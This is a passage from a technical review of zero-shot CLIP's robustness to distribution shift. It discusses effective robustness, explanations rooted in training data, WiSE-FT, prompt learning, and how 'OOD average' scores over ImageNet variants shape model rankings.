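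| Entity13 (groups of ImageNet classes) | 77.5% | 92.6% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-100 with its 20 broad labels | 59.6% | 85.3% | 65.0% |
| ObjectNet, modified to have a hierarchy | 53.1% | 85.3% | 53.5% |

The broad CIFAR-100 label "large man-made outdoor things" covers bridges, roads, castles and skyscrapers. Such a label describes individual pictures poorly compared with a specific one like "castle". CHiLS improves accuracy less as the labels become more specific. With ImageNet's own hierarchy, it raised accuracy from 67.4% to 97.1% for top-level labels, but only from 63.0% to 65.1% at the sixth level, where 96% of the labels are ordinary ImageNet classes.

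On the seven datasets with known subclasses, using them raised average accuracy from 70.0% to 85.1%. GPT-3's subclasses raised the average over all 15 listed datasets only from 73.3% to 74.5%, and lowered it to 71.6% without the multiplication. Novack and colleagues also tried adding ImageNet classes that belonged under a label but did not occur in the dataset, which lowered accuracy by only 0.6 to 2.2 points on the four datasets they tested.

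Pooling works well when the member classes cover nearly everything that the label covers. In the datasets with known subclasses, every picture fits one of them. In YouTube-BB, most people are not baseball players, bridegrooms or scuba divers, so the label's own name, "person", describes them better.

### Is it a fair comparison?

A classifier with fixed outputs cannot use the class lists that helped CLIP. Replacing ImageNet's class names with a dataset's own can raise CLIP's accuracy, but the pictures and the image encoder stay the same, so the gain is not evidence that CLIP is more robust to a change of pictures. Effective robustness makes the difference look larger because its baseline comes from ImageNet classifiers. If a bad mapping lowers all these classifiers' scores on YTBB-Robust, any model that avoids the mapping appears above the baseline.

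Someone using CLIP to find people in videos would type "person", so forbidding that label in a test would be artificial. CLIP's ability to accept new labels without training is a real advantage, and a comparison of complete systems should include it.

The two advantages can be measured separately. Testing CLIP with ImageNet's names and the same pooling as the ImageNet classifiers shows how well it handles the new pictures, and the further gain from using the dataset's own names shows the value of flexible labels. An evaluator can also avoid most of the problem by keeping only labels with a single counterpart, such as the 102 in DomainNet, but this makes the test narrower. The issue is small for the five test sets at the centre of the robustness debate, since only ObjectNet has its own labels. It matters much more for averages that include the video sets.

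## Zero-shot CLIP's robustness and its explanations, 2021 to 2023

CLIP's reputation for robustness began with its average accuracy on seven test sets: ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and the two video sets. Radford and colleagues compared each model's mean accuracy on these sets with its mean accuracy on the matching class subsets of ImageNet. For each video set, they averaged the single-frame and worst-frame results.

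### The seven-set result

By this measure, a ResNet-101 made five times as many mistakes on the shifted sets as on ImageNet. That ratio is possible only because the ImageNet error was measured on matched classes. A ResNet-101 gets about 24% of all ImageNet pictures wrong, and five times that is more than 100%, so its error on the matched subsets must have been 20% or less.

All the zero-shot CLIP models had much higher effective robustness than ImageNet models, and they reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and shifted accuracy by up to 75%. For example, if an ImageNet classifier lost 40 points, a CLIP model with the same ImageNet accuracy and a 75% smaller gap would lose 10. The reduction varied by test set. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports a drop on ImageNet-V2 of about 12 points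 for most ImageNet models and 6 points for CLIP.

ImageNet-A makes the average gap look larger. Because it was adversarially filtered, it alone accounts for about 12 points of the ResNet-101's average gap.

Wang, Jia and colleagues also found that every CLIP model they tested had effective robustness on natural shifts. On the rest of their benchmark, CLIP was generally no more robust than the corresponding standard models, so the advantage that needs explaining is specific to natural shifts.

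### Fitting CLIP to ImageNet

To see whether CLIP's robustness depends on not having trained on ImageNet, Radford and colleagues left the image encoder as it was and fitted a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to the features it computes for ImageNet's training pictures. This classifier then replaced the one made from class names:

| Test set | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | +9.2 points, to 85.4% |
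| ImageNet-V2 | A clear gain |
| The two video sets | No significant change |
| ImageNet-A | -1.9 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | -2.8 points |
| ObjectNet | -3.8 points |
| ImageNet-R | -4.7 points |

Fitting CLIP to ImageNet raised its accuracy there by about as much as the field had gained in three years, but its average accuracy on the seven shifted sets fell slightly. Accuracy did rise on ImageNet-V2, which was built by copying ImageNet's procedure, and Radford and colleagues took this as a sign that fitting had helped mainly with pictures very close to ImageNet's.

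Effective robustness fell much more than accuracy on the shifted pictures did, because higher ImageNet accuracy raises the accuracy expected on those pictures. On the example line used earlier ($w = 1$, $b = -0.6$), the expected accuracy rises from about 64% to about 76% when ImageNet accuracy rises from 76.2% to 85.4%. A model whose shifted accuracy stays the same therefore loses 12.5 points of effective robustness. The fitted CLIP models had about the same effective robustness as the best earlier ImageNet models.

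The higher expectation does not explain all of zero-shot CLIP's robustness. Radford and colleagues also fitted classifiers to small ImageNet samples of 1 to 128 pictures per class. With 16 pictures per class, the classifier matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but was less robust. Either fitting to ImageNet pictures reduces robustness somewhat, or class vectors made from text generalize better to other kinds of picture. The experiment doesn't show which, because the two classifiers differ in both respects.

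Radford and colleagues cautioned that these results do not necessarily mean that training on ImageNet causes the robustness gap. CLIP's large and varied training data, or its use of language, could have made it robust in any case. They could not say confidently whether the 9.2 points came from patterns specific to ImageNet. They also acknowledged having repeatedly checked accuracy on full validation sets while developing CLIP, so its development was not strictly zero-shot.

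Radford and colleagues also reported a failure on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where zero-shot CLIP scored 88%, worse than logistic regression on the raw pixels. Almost no pictures in CLIP's training data resembled MNIST digits. The researchers concluded that CLIP does little to fix the brittleness of deep learning and instead depends on training data varied enough that most test pictures resemble something in it.

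### Candidate causes

CLIP differs from an ImageNet classifier in several ways at once. Fang and colleagues listed five possible causes of its robustness and looked for comparisons that would isolate each one:

| Possible cause | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Number of training pictures | Random fractions of one dataset |
| Captions instead of class labels in training | The same pictures with captions and with labels |
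| Text prompts at test time | One trained CLIP model with many different prompts |
| Contrastive objective | Contrastive and ordinary training on ImageNet |
| Source of the training pictures | Similar training on different datasets |

Fang and colleagues ruled out the number of training pictures as an explanation for CLIP's robustness, based on the 2020 testbed's experiments with random fractions of ImageNet. However, those experiments cover only the effect of adding more pictures of the same kind. Radford and colleagues had found that the design and size of the image encoder made no difference to CLIP's robustness.

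Zero-shot CLIP may also be robust because it was not trained on ImageNet, an explanation Radford and colleagues had tried to test by fitting CLIP to ImageNet. This effect is hard to separate from that of the source of the training pictures, because a model trained on pictures from elsewhere has usually not trained on ImageNet.

### ImageNet-Captions: the same pictures with captions and with labels

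Many of ImageNet's pictures came from Flickr, where the people who posted them had also written titles, descriptions and tags. Fang and colleagues recovered this text to build ImageNet-Captions:

1. They began with the web addresses of the images in the full ImageNet collection. They kept those that led to Flickr and belonged to one of the 1,000 classes, which left 642,147 images. Only "teddy bear" had none.
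2. They used duplicate detection to remove images that were not in the ImageNet training set, and they removed text that contained profanity.
3. They paired each of the remaining 463,622 images with its title, description and tags, and kept its ImageNet label.

The captions are ordinary web text in 127 languages, about 90% of it English. The text contains the class name for 94% of the images. It can also match the label only loosely. For example, an image labeled "drake" is titled "Reflected Duck".

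Fang and colleagues trained a small CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder on the pictures and captions, and an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier on the same pictures and their labels, so any difference in robustness would have to come from the captions and the training method. On most of the shifted sets, the two kinds of model followed roughly the same line, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP.

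They also tried two changes to see whether language could improve robustness. Starting from OpenAI's text encoder, already trained on 400 million captions, raised accuracy but not effective robustness. Replacing the captions with "A photo of a {label}." raised ImageNet accuracy from 31.5% to 50.5%, close to the ordinary classifier's 48.7%, but did not improve effective robustness either.

The main weakness of these experiments is the low accuracy of the models. The CLIP model trained on full captions scored 31.5% on ImageNet, 10.9% on ImageNet-R and 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch, while OpenAI's best CLIP model scored 76.2% on ImageNet. The experiments would not detect a benefit of language that appears only in much more accurate models.

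### Web pictures without a language model

Fang and colleagues also ran the reverse test, keeping the web pictures and removing most of the language. They used SimCLR to train an image encoder on only the pictures from YFCC-15M, a collection of captioned Flickr photographs. SimCLR makes two distorted copies of each picture and trains the network to give them similar embeddings.

The encoder still needed class labels. Fang and colleagues searched the titles and descriptions for the names of ImageNet classes and kept the pictures that matched exactly one class. This gave them 1.69 million labelled pictures, about 11% of the collection, on which they trained the encoder further as an ordinary classifier. They compared the result with a CLIP model that had the same type of encoder and had learned from all the captions:

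| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet accuracy | Average on shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| SimCLR, then classification | 35.7% | 18.8% |

Both models' average accuracy on the shifted test sets was about 53% of their ImageNet accuracy, and their effective robustness was similar. The second model's labels still came from captions, but it had no text encoder, so it could not have gained its robustness from learning language.

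The choice of prompts did not explain CLIP's robustness either. In more than a hundred runs, Fang and colleagues varied the class names and the number of templates, and put random words around the names. Some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate. Mixing a model's answers with random guesses also raises effective robustness, because a guess is as likely to be right on one test set as on another, which narrows the accuracy gap between test sets.

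Contrastive training alone brought little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues tested ImageNet-trained versions of SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV, which learn by comparing images. All three stayed close to the trend line for ordinary classifiers.

Fang and colleagues concluded that the source of the training images accounts for nearly all of CLIP's robustness. In their view, language helps indirectly, because captions let developers train on varied images without paying people to label them. The experiments are good evidence that training on YFCC and training on ImageNet lead to different results, but weaker evidence that diversity is the reason, since the two collections differ in many ways and the experiments did not vary diversity separately.

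### When the training method does matter

*Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022) compared CLIP models with ordinary classifiers whose labels came from captions, much as in the YFCC test. The classifiers were always less robust than CLIP when trained on YFCC, but sometimes more robust when trained on CC-12M or on 15 million pairs from LAION, two collections of captioned web images.

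Some of their YFCC results show how much the selection of pictures matters:

| Pictures from YFCC | Training | ImageNet accuracy | Average on shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million at random | CLIP | 11.9% | 5.4% |
| 2.3 million whose captions match an ImageNet class name | CLIP | 14.8% | 8.7% |
| 2.3 million whose captions match an ImageNet class name | Classifier | 12.4% | 6.5% |
| 2.2 million whose captions match the team's own list of terms | CLIP | 16.7% | 10.8% |
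| 2.2 million whose captions match the team's own list of terms | Classifier | 15.1% | 8.4% |

Selecting the training images by caption doubled CLIP's average accuracy on the shifted test sets but raised its ImageNet accuracy by only 40%, with hardly any change in dataset size. This fits the view that data is the main cause of CLIP's robustness. It also means that "trained on YFCC" is an incomplete description of the data, because the results depend on how developers filter the collection. With either filter, CLIP did better than the classifier on both measures, which is harder to reconcile with the claim that the training method hardly matters.

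Feuer, Joshi and Hegde also warned against extending trends from weak models to strong ones when the models differ in training method. Their warning applies to Fang and colleagues' experiments and to the table above, where no model reaches 17% accuracy on ImageNet.

In *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023), Feuer, Joshi and colleagues reduced the task to 100 ImageNet classes so they could compare more accurate models. They trained a ResNet-50 classifier on 2.4 million images from ImageNet, YFCC, LAION and OpenImages. It was about as robust as the ResNet-50 CLIP that OpenAI trained on 400 million images. This level of robustness therefore does not require training on captions, at least on a narrow task. However, the classifier had the advantage of being trained for exactly the classes in the test, and only 35 of those classes occur in ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A.

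### Judging models by two reference sets

All these studies use ImageNet accuracy to predict how well a model should do on other test sets. Shi and colleagues questioned this for models trained on data other than ImageNet, because the result of their comparison between YFCC and ImageNet models on ImageNet-V2 reversed when they replaced ImageNet accuracy with a different reference.

The same reversal occurs with classifiers trained without captions. Shi and colleagues tested classifiers on CIFAR-10.2, a newer test set for CIFAR-10. Those trained on ImageNet looked more robust than those trained on CIFAR-10 when CIFAR-10 was the reference, and less robust when ImageNet was.

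They solved this by using both references at once. YFCC and LAION have no class labels, so they searched the tags (for YFCC) or captions (for LAION) for ImageNet class names and kept pictures that matched exactly one class. For every class with at least 100 of these pictures, they held back 50 from training. The YFCC test set has 22,550 pictures in 451 classes, and the LAION test set has 20,400 in 408.

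If $x$ is a model's accuracy on ImageNet and $y$ its accuracy on the web test set, the expected accuracy on a shifted set is

$$\beta(x, y) = \mathrm{expit}\big(w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y) + b\big)$$

and effective robustness is again the actual accuracy minus the expected one. On the logit scale, the earlier baseline is a line and this one is a plane. Take invented values of $w_x = 0.7$, $w_y = 0.5$ and $b = -0.5$, and two models that both score 60% on ImageNet:

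| Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Web accuracy | Expected shifted accuracy | Actual shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 60% | 40% | 39.7% | 40% |
| Web pictures | 60% | 70% | 55.2% | 55% |

With ImageNet as the only reference, both models have the same expected accuracy, so the web model looks 15 points more robust. With both references, each model does about as well as expected.

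For the LAION comparison, Shi and colleagues fitted the plane to 107 models. Some had trained on ImageNet, some on 15 million LAION pairs, and some on mixtures of the two. Training on random fractions of the data gave a wide range of accuracies. Adding the second reference improved the fit and removed most of the LAION models' apparent advantage:

| Shifted set | $R^2$, ImageNet only | $R^2$, both references | LAION models' effective robustness, ImageNet only | LAION models' effective robustness, both references |
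|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.992 | 0.999 | 1.42 points | -0.03 points |
| ImageNet-R | 0.216 | 0.982 | 9.48 points | -0.65 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.281 | 0.937 | 8.71 points | -1.10 points |
| ObjectNet | 0.849 | 0.906 | 4.24 points | 1.77 points |
| Average | | | 5.96 points | 0.00 points |

In the separate comparison with YFCC, the average effective robustness of the YFCC models fell from 2.59 to 0.77 points.

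The figure of 5.96 points understates the initial gap between the groups, because Shi and colleagues fitted their baseline to all 107 models, whereas the 2020 testbed used only standard ImageNet models for its baseline. The ImageNet models averaged 5.05 points below Shi and colleagues' line, so the LAION models were about 11 points ahead of them. Fitting one line to both groups also explains the low $R^2$ on ImageNet-R, since the groups are too far apart for a single line to fit both.

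The better fit may be misleading, because any second measurement that distinguished LAION models from ImageNet models would account for much of the difference between them, whether or not it had anything to do with robustness. The models trained on mixtures allow a check. When Shi and colleagues fitted the plane without them, its predictions for these models were off by an average of 0.5 points on ImageNet-V2, 1.6 on ImageNet-R, 2.6 on ImageNet-Sketch and 2.9 on ObjectNet. Accuracy on LAION pictures therefore seems to help predict accuracy under distribution shift, though less precisely for ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet.

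A LAION model still classifies far more renditions correctly than an ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy, whichever measure of robustness is used. Shi and colleagues agree with Fang and colleagues that this difference comes from the training data, but they do not count it as robustness. They argue that LAION training makes a model better at web pictures, and that its accuracy on the shifted sets is about what its accuracy on ImageNet and on web pictures would predict.

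### What the second reference leaves unexplained

The method requires test pictures from each model's training distribution, so nobody outside OpenAI can apply it to the original CLIP models. Shi and colleagues' result for LAION and YFCC makes a similar explanation plausible for OpenAI's CLIP but does not test it.

Shi and colleagues also tried the plane on models they had not used to fit it. These included models from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, that had trained on the full set of 400 million LAION pairs:

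| Shifted set | OpenCLIP's effective robustness, ImageNet only | OpenCLIP's effective robustness, both references |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 4.70 points | 0.38 points |
| ImageNet-R | 39.80 points | 7.49 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 38.92 points | -1.31 points |
| ObjectNet | 6.94 points | -1.35 points |
| Average | 22.59 points | 1.30 points |

Although the average is 1.30, 7.49 points remain on ImageNet-R. These could reflect robustness to renditions, or they could be a prediction error, because the plane comes from LAION models that had trained on 15 million pairs and used a different type of encoder.

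Two other methods also kept some advantage. SLIP, which adds SimCLR to CLIP's training, had an average advantage of 3.19 points when trained on YFCC. WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of a model before and after further training on ImageNet, had an average advantage of 4.68 points with LAION models. Shi and colleagues drew no firm conclusion from either result, because both methods may change what counts as the training distribution.

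The method also assumes that ImageNet and the web test set resemble each other more than either resembles the shifted sets. This is doubtful if LAION contains many sketches and renditions, because accuracy on LAION would then partly measure the same skill as ImageNet-R. Shi and colleagues themselves say it is unclear whether the shifted sets are still OOD for models trained on so much data.

### Controlled tests from 2025 and 2026

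Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, repeated the comparison of training with and without language on more data than ImageNet-Captions offers. They trained CLIP and DINO, a method that learns from images alone, on the same 10 million web images with the same type of encoder. With a linear classifier on top, accuracy fell by almost 13 points from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 for both models, from 65.8% to 53.0% for CLIP and from 66.4% to 53.5% for DINO.

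CLIP was much better at telling car models apart (74.7% against 54.1%), so language did improve some skills. The robustness result is limited because ImageNet-V2 was the only shifted ImageNet set in the test, and Radford and colleagues had already found that fitting a linear classifier to ImageNet removes most of CLIP's advantage.

*CLIMP* (2026) replaces CLIP's usual encoders with Mamba, a different kind of network, and reports 35.2% average accuracy on five ImageNet variants, 2.0 points above the best transformer in the comparison. It also reports beating a CLIP model trained on 167 times as much data, apparently on ImageNet-O, a companion set to ImageNet-A, and concludes that network design can matter more than the amount of data. But these results are raw accuracies, not effective robustness, so they don't show whether the design helps specifically with shifted images or raises accuracy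 everywhere.

The claim about diversity finally got a direct test from Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*. They trained small CLIP models on ImageNet-Captions or similar data and added pictures from DomainNet's other styles, such as clip art and paintings, while keeping the total size of the training data comparable. They then tested the models on a fixed group of classes in one style. For sketches, the results were:

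| Training data | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and every other style, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| Photographs, every other style, and sketches of other DomainNet classes | 28.1% |
| Photographs, every other style, and sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 36.9% |
| All styles, with sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

Adding other styles raised accuracy by more than 10 points even though the model saw no sketches from DomainNet. This is better evidence for the effect of diversity than the comparison of YFCC with ImageNet, because size and training method stayed roughly the same. Ordinary classifiers also became more robust with more varied styles, but CLIP remained more robust than they were, so the training method may also contribute.

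Sketches of other classes helped only if those classes were not among the possible answers. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model otherwise learned the shortcut of assigning every sketch to a class it had already seen as sketches. Training on varied styles also had limits. On DomainNet's quick doodles, a model whose training included doodles of only some classes got 50.7% right for those classes and 1.7% for the rest, although it had seen the rest in all the other styles.

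## How an average over the test sets became a standard score, 2021 to 2026

Radford and colleagues summarised CLIP's robustness in 2021 as a mean over seven shifted test sets. Later papers averaged over different sets, and by 2026 those on adapting CLIP usually used four: ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. These papers often call the mean an "OOD average" and rank methods by it, sometimes on differences of a tenth of a point.

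### WiSE-FT and the five-set average

Fine-tuning CLIP, or training it further, on ImageNet raises its ImageNet accuracy but usually lowers its accuracy on other kinds of images. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) looked for a way to keep the gain while avoiding that loss. Their main average covers five test sets because they moved the two video sets to a separate group of tests.

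Their method, WiSE-FT, first fine-tunes the zero-shot model in the ordinary way. It then takes a weighted average of every number in the network before and after fine-tuning. If $\theta_0$ stands for the zero-shot weights and $\theta_1$ for the fine-tuned ones, the new weights are

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, a weight that fine-tuning moved from 0.2 to 0.4 becomes 0.3. The averaged network takes no more compute to run than the original. Because the fine-tuned network started from the original, the two can be averaged this way, and accuracy stays high all the way along the straight line between their weights. Averaging two networks that started from different random weights normally gives one that is no more accurate than chance. Wortsman and colleagues report this as an observation and do not fully explain it.

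For CLIP's best model, ViT-L/14@336px, which takes pictures 336 pixels wide, they list these accuracies (in %):

| Model | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | R | A | ObjectNet | Mean of the five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.2 | 70.1 | 60.2 | 88.9 | 77.2 | 70.0 | 73.3 |
| Fine-tuned | 86.2 | 76.8 | 57.9 | 79.8 | 65.4 | 63.3 | 68.6 |
| WiSE-FT, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 86.8 | 79.5 | 64.7 | 89.4 | 79.9 | 71.1 | 76.9 |

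WiSE-FT beats both other models on every set, so it would come first however the sets were weighted. The order of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models is less clear, because fine-tuning gains 6.7 points on ImageNet-V2 but loses on the other four sets. The loss of 11.8 points on ImageNet-A makes up about half of the net drop in the mean.

ImageNet accuracy was a poor guide to which fine-tuned model would do well elsewhere. Two learning rates (the size of the steps in training) gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other, while accuracy on the shifted sets differed by as much as 8 points. A researcher who wants a high average is therefore tempted to choose settings using the shifted sets, which would bring back the adaptive overfitting that ImageNet-V2 was built to detect. Wortsman and colleagues recommend $\alpha = 0.5$ when nothing is known about the new pictures. They show that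 the best $\alpha$ would have raised the mean only from 76.9% to 77.4%.

### Prompt learning and the four-set average

Another group of methods leaves CLIP's encoders alone and changes only the prompt. Hebbalaguppe, Kandar and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting without Panic*, describe how the main ones developed. CoOp replaces the words "a photo of a" with vectors that it learns from labelled pictures. The developers of CoCoOp found that CoOp's prompts did poorly on data unlike the training data, and they made the prompt depend on the picture as well. TPT (test-time prompt tuning) needs no labels, because it adjusts the prompt separately for each test picture:

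1. Make many altered copies of the picture, for example by cropping it.
2. Classify each copy, and keep the copies on which CLIP is most confident.
3. Average the class probabilities over these copies.
4. Change the prompt so that the average becomes more concentrated on a few classes, then classify the picture with the new prompt.

The quantity that TPT lowers in the last step is the entropy of the averaged probabilities $\bar{p}$,

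$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i} \bar{p}(y_i)\,\log \bar{p}(y_i)$$

which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has the same share.

CoOp, CoCoOp and TPT report results on ImageNet-V2, Sketch, A and R. These four sets use ImageNet's classes, so a prompt learned on ImageNet can be tested on them without mapping labels.

Outside prompt learning, *CYCLIP* (Goel, Rossi and colleagues, 2022) used the same four sets to test a new way of training CLIP and reported an average gain of 17%, which is a mean of relative gains. On ImageNet-Sketch, for instance, accuracy rose from 10.37% to 12.26%, a gain of 1.9 points, or 18% in relative terms. Averaging relative gains gives the most weight to sets on which a model does badly, since a rise from 4% to 5% counts as a gain of 25%. The largest relative gain was on ImageNet-A.

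Papers from 2026 still use the four-set mean. *IMA & TMA* (Vempati, Kadava and Mopuri, 2026) uses an "OOD Average" of the four sets to rank its methods for adjusting embeddings at test time. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same mean to compare 23 methods.

Wortsman and colleagues had avoided the term "out-of-distribution" as imprecise for zero-shot models, and their column heading was simply "Avg shifts".

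### Other lists under similar names

DataComp, a 2023 benchmark for ways of choosing CLIP's training data, adds ImageNet-O to the five sets to make a distribution-shift group of six. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also averages six, but its sixth is ImageNet itself. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) averages only three and reports ImageNet-A in a separate column with a related set. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) tests on four sets, but uses ObjectNet where most papers use ImageNet-V2.

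| Average | Sets included |
|---|---|
| CLIP | V2, Sketch, R, A, ObjectNet, two video sets |
| WiSE-FT | V2, Sketch, R, A, ObjectNet |
| CoOp, CoCoOp, TPT and later test-time methods | V2, Sketch, R, A |
| DataComp | V2, Sketch, R, A, ObjectNet, ImageNet-O |
| Perception Encoder | V2, Sketch, R, A, ObjectNet, ImageNet |
| *The Geometry of Robustness* | V2, Sketch, R |

The choice of test sets changes how large an effect looks. In *The Geometry of Robustness*, fine-tuning a smaller CLIP model (ViT-B/16) on ImageNet lowers the three-set mean by 2.2 points, from 62.6% to 60.4%. Adding the paper's ImageNet-A scores, which gives the usual four-set mean, increases the drop to 5.0 points.

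### Scores from 2021 to 2025

Bolya and colleagues compared their Perception Encoder, from Meta, with the strongest image-text models of April 2025. One was SigLIP 2, from Google, which learns to judge for every picture and caption whether the two belong together. Another was CoCa, a Google model from 2022 that was never released. The table sets their figures beside those of the best CLIP model of 2021 (in %):

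| Model | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | R | A | ObjectNet | Mean of V2, Sketch, R, A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14@336px (2021) | 76.2 | 70.1 | 60.2 | 88.9 | 77.2 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| CoCa (2022) | 86.3 | 80.7 | 77.6 | 96.5 | 90.2 | 82.7 | 86.3 |
| SigLIP 2, largest (2025) | 85.0 | 79.8 | 77.4 | 96.6 | 90.5 | 88.0 | 86.1 |
| Perception Encoder, largest (2025) | 85.4 | 80.2 | 76.5 | 96.5 | 92.6 | 88.2 | 86.5 |

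The newer models all score far above CLIP on every set. They are hard to tell apart by their four-set mean, which rose by only 0.2 points from CoCa to Perception Encoder. Scores on ObjectNet, which that mean excludes, rose by 5.5 points over the same three years. All three models score about 96.5% on ImageNet-R, so that set is now of little use for ranking the best models.

The 88.2% on ObjectNet is for the 113 classes it shares with ImageNet. When Bolya and colleagues used all 313 ObjectNet classes, Perception Encoder scored 79.0% and SigLIP 2 scored 78.1%.

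In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) report their model's scores on ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet in separate columns, without an average, and leave out the other three sets. Bolya and colleagues therefore had to run SigLIP 2 on those three sets themselves, though they say they used the same settings as for their own model.

### Equal weights, unequal influence

The mean gives each set the same weight, whatever its size. ImageNet-Sketch has 50,889 pictures and ImageNet-A has 7,500, so one picture in ImageNet-A counts as much as nearly seven sketches. Equal weighting is easy to defend because each set represents a kind of shift. Pooling all 98,389 pictures would make sketches account for more than half of the score simply because ImageNet-Sketch is the largest set.

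The average also weights classes unevenly. ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R have 200 classes each, while ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch have 1,000 each. If each set's images were spread evenly over its classes, a class in all four sets would count six times as much as one in only ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch. Huang and colleagues report that CLIP's mean accuracy on the four sets is 9.5 points lower than its accuracy on all of ImageNet, but they do not match the classes.

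For ranking models, what matters most is how widely their scores differ on each set. If all the models score the same on a set, it changes the mean but never the order. Huang and colleagues' results for CLIP ViT-B/16 and 23 ways of adapting it show large differences in spread:

| Set | Pictures | Zero-shot CLIP | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 60.9% | 60.0% to 64.0% |
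| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 74.0% | 71.7% to 79.3% |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 47.9% | 46.8% to 58.4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 46.1% | 35.8% to 52.1% |
| Mean of the four | | 57.2% | 55.6% to 63.0% |

One method did exceptionally badly on ImageNet-Sketch, and without it the range for that test set would be about half as wide. TPS has the highest mean score, 5.8 points above zero-shot CLIP, and 45% of that gain comes from ImageNet-A.

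ImageNet-V2 has the smallest spread, and its results largely duplicate ImageNet accuracy. In Tschannen and colleagues' comparison, where ImageNet accuracy ranges from 67.7% to 85.0%, accuracy is 5.2 to 8.1 points lower on ImageNet-V2 than on ImageNet in 38 of 39 rows. (The exception, an OpenCLIP model, would fit this range if its ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet figures had been swapped by mistake.) Two of the models, SigLIP and DFN, both score 76.2% on ImageNet but differ by 1.3 points on ImageNet-V2 and 7.5 on ObjectNet.

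ImageNet-V2 makes up a quarter of the four-set mean, and accuracy on it closely tracks ImageNet accuracy. A method that improves ImageNet accuracy by four points should therefore gain about one point on the mean through ImageNet-V2 alone, even if its accuracy on sketches, renditions and hard photographs stays the same.

### When ImageNet-A decides the order

ImageNet-A has the opposite effect, as its steep line in the 2020 testbed suggests. Zero-shot models do not follow that line, but they still differ enormously on ImageNet-A. The best CLIP model of 2021 and a small SigLIP model have the same ImageNet accuracy, and their order depends on whether the mean includes this set:

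| Model | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | R | A | Mean of four | Mean without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14@336px | 76.2 | 70.1 | 60.2 | 88.9 | 77.2 | 74.1 | 73.1 |
| SigLIP-B/16 | 76.2 | 69.5 | 67.9 | 90.2 | 45.1 | 68.2 | 75.9 |

CLIP's mean is almost six points higher than SigLIP's when ImageNet-A is included, but almost three points lower when it is left out. CLIP's image encoder is larger and takes images 336 pixels wide instead of 224, which probably helps with small or partly hidden objects. Both means are correct, but seeing only one would mislead a reader about how the two models compare.

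The same thing happens in published rankings. Bolya and colleagues present Perception Encoder as the first model to overtake SigLIP 2 and Google's unreleased models on their six-set average. It leads SigLIP 2 at all three of the sizes they compared:

| Size | Perception Encoder, six sets | SigLIP 2, six sets | Perception Encoder, without A | SigLIP 2, without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (B) | 73.2% | 73.1% | 75.4% | 76.8% |
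| Medium (L) | 83.9% | 83.3% | 82.9% | 83.2% |
| Largest | 86.6% | 86.2% | 85.4% | 85.4% |

Without ImageNet-A in the average, Perception Encoder falls behind at two sizes and ties at the third. It may well be better at difficult photographs, but these figures don't support the broader claim that it is "more robust on average".

Vempati and colleagues' best method, TMA, averages 60.75% over the four sets, compared with 59.94% for TPT. It beats TPT by 3.6 points on ImageNet-A and 0.2 on ImageNet-V2, but scores slightly lower on the other two. Without ImageNet-A, TPT's average is 0.1 points higher than TMA's.

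### Sampling error and the size of claimed gains

Each test set is a sample of the pictures that its builders might have collected, and another sample would have given slightly different scores. If a model has accuracy $p$ on $n$ independently drawn pictures, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For CLIP ViT-B/16 this is 0.49 points on ImageNet-V2, 0.58 on ImageNet-A, 0.25 on ImageNet-R and 0.22 on ImageNet-Sketch. The standard error of the mean of four independent sets is

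$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{4}\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_1^2 + \mathrm{SE}_2^2 + \mathrm{SE}_3^2 + \mathrm{SE}_4^2}$$

which comes to 0.21 points, or about 0.4 either way at 95% confidence. ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A contribute most of this error because they have the fewest pictures.

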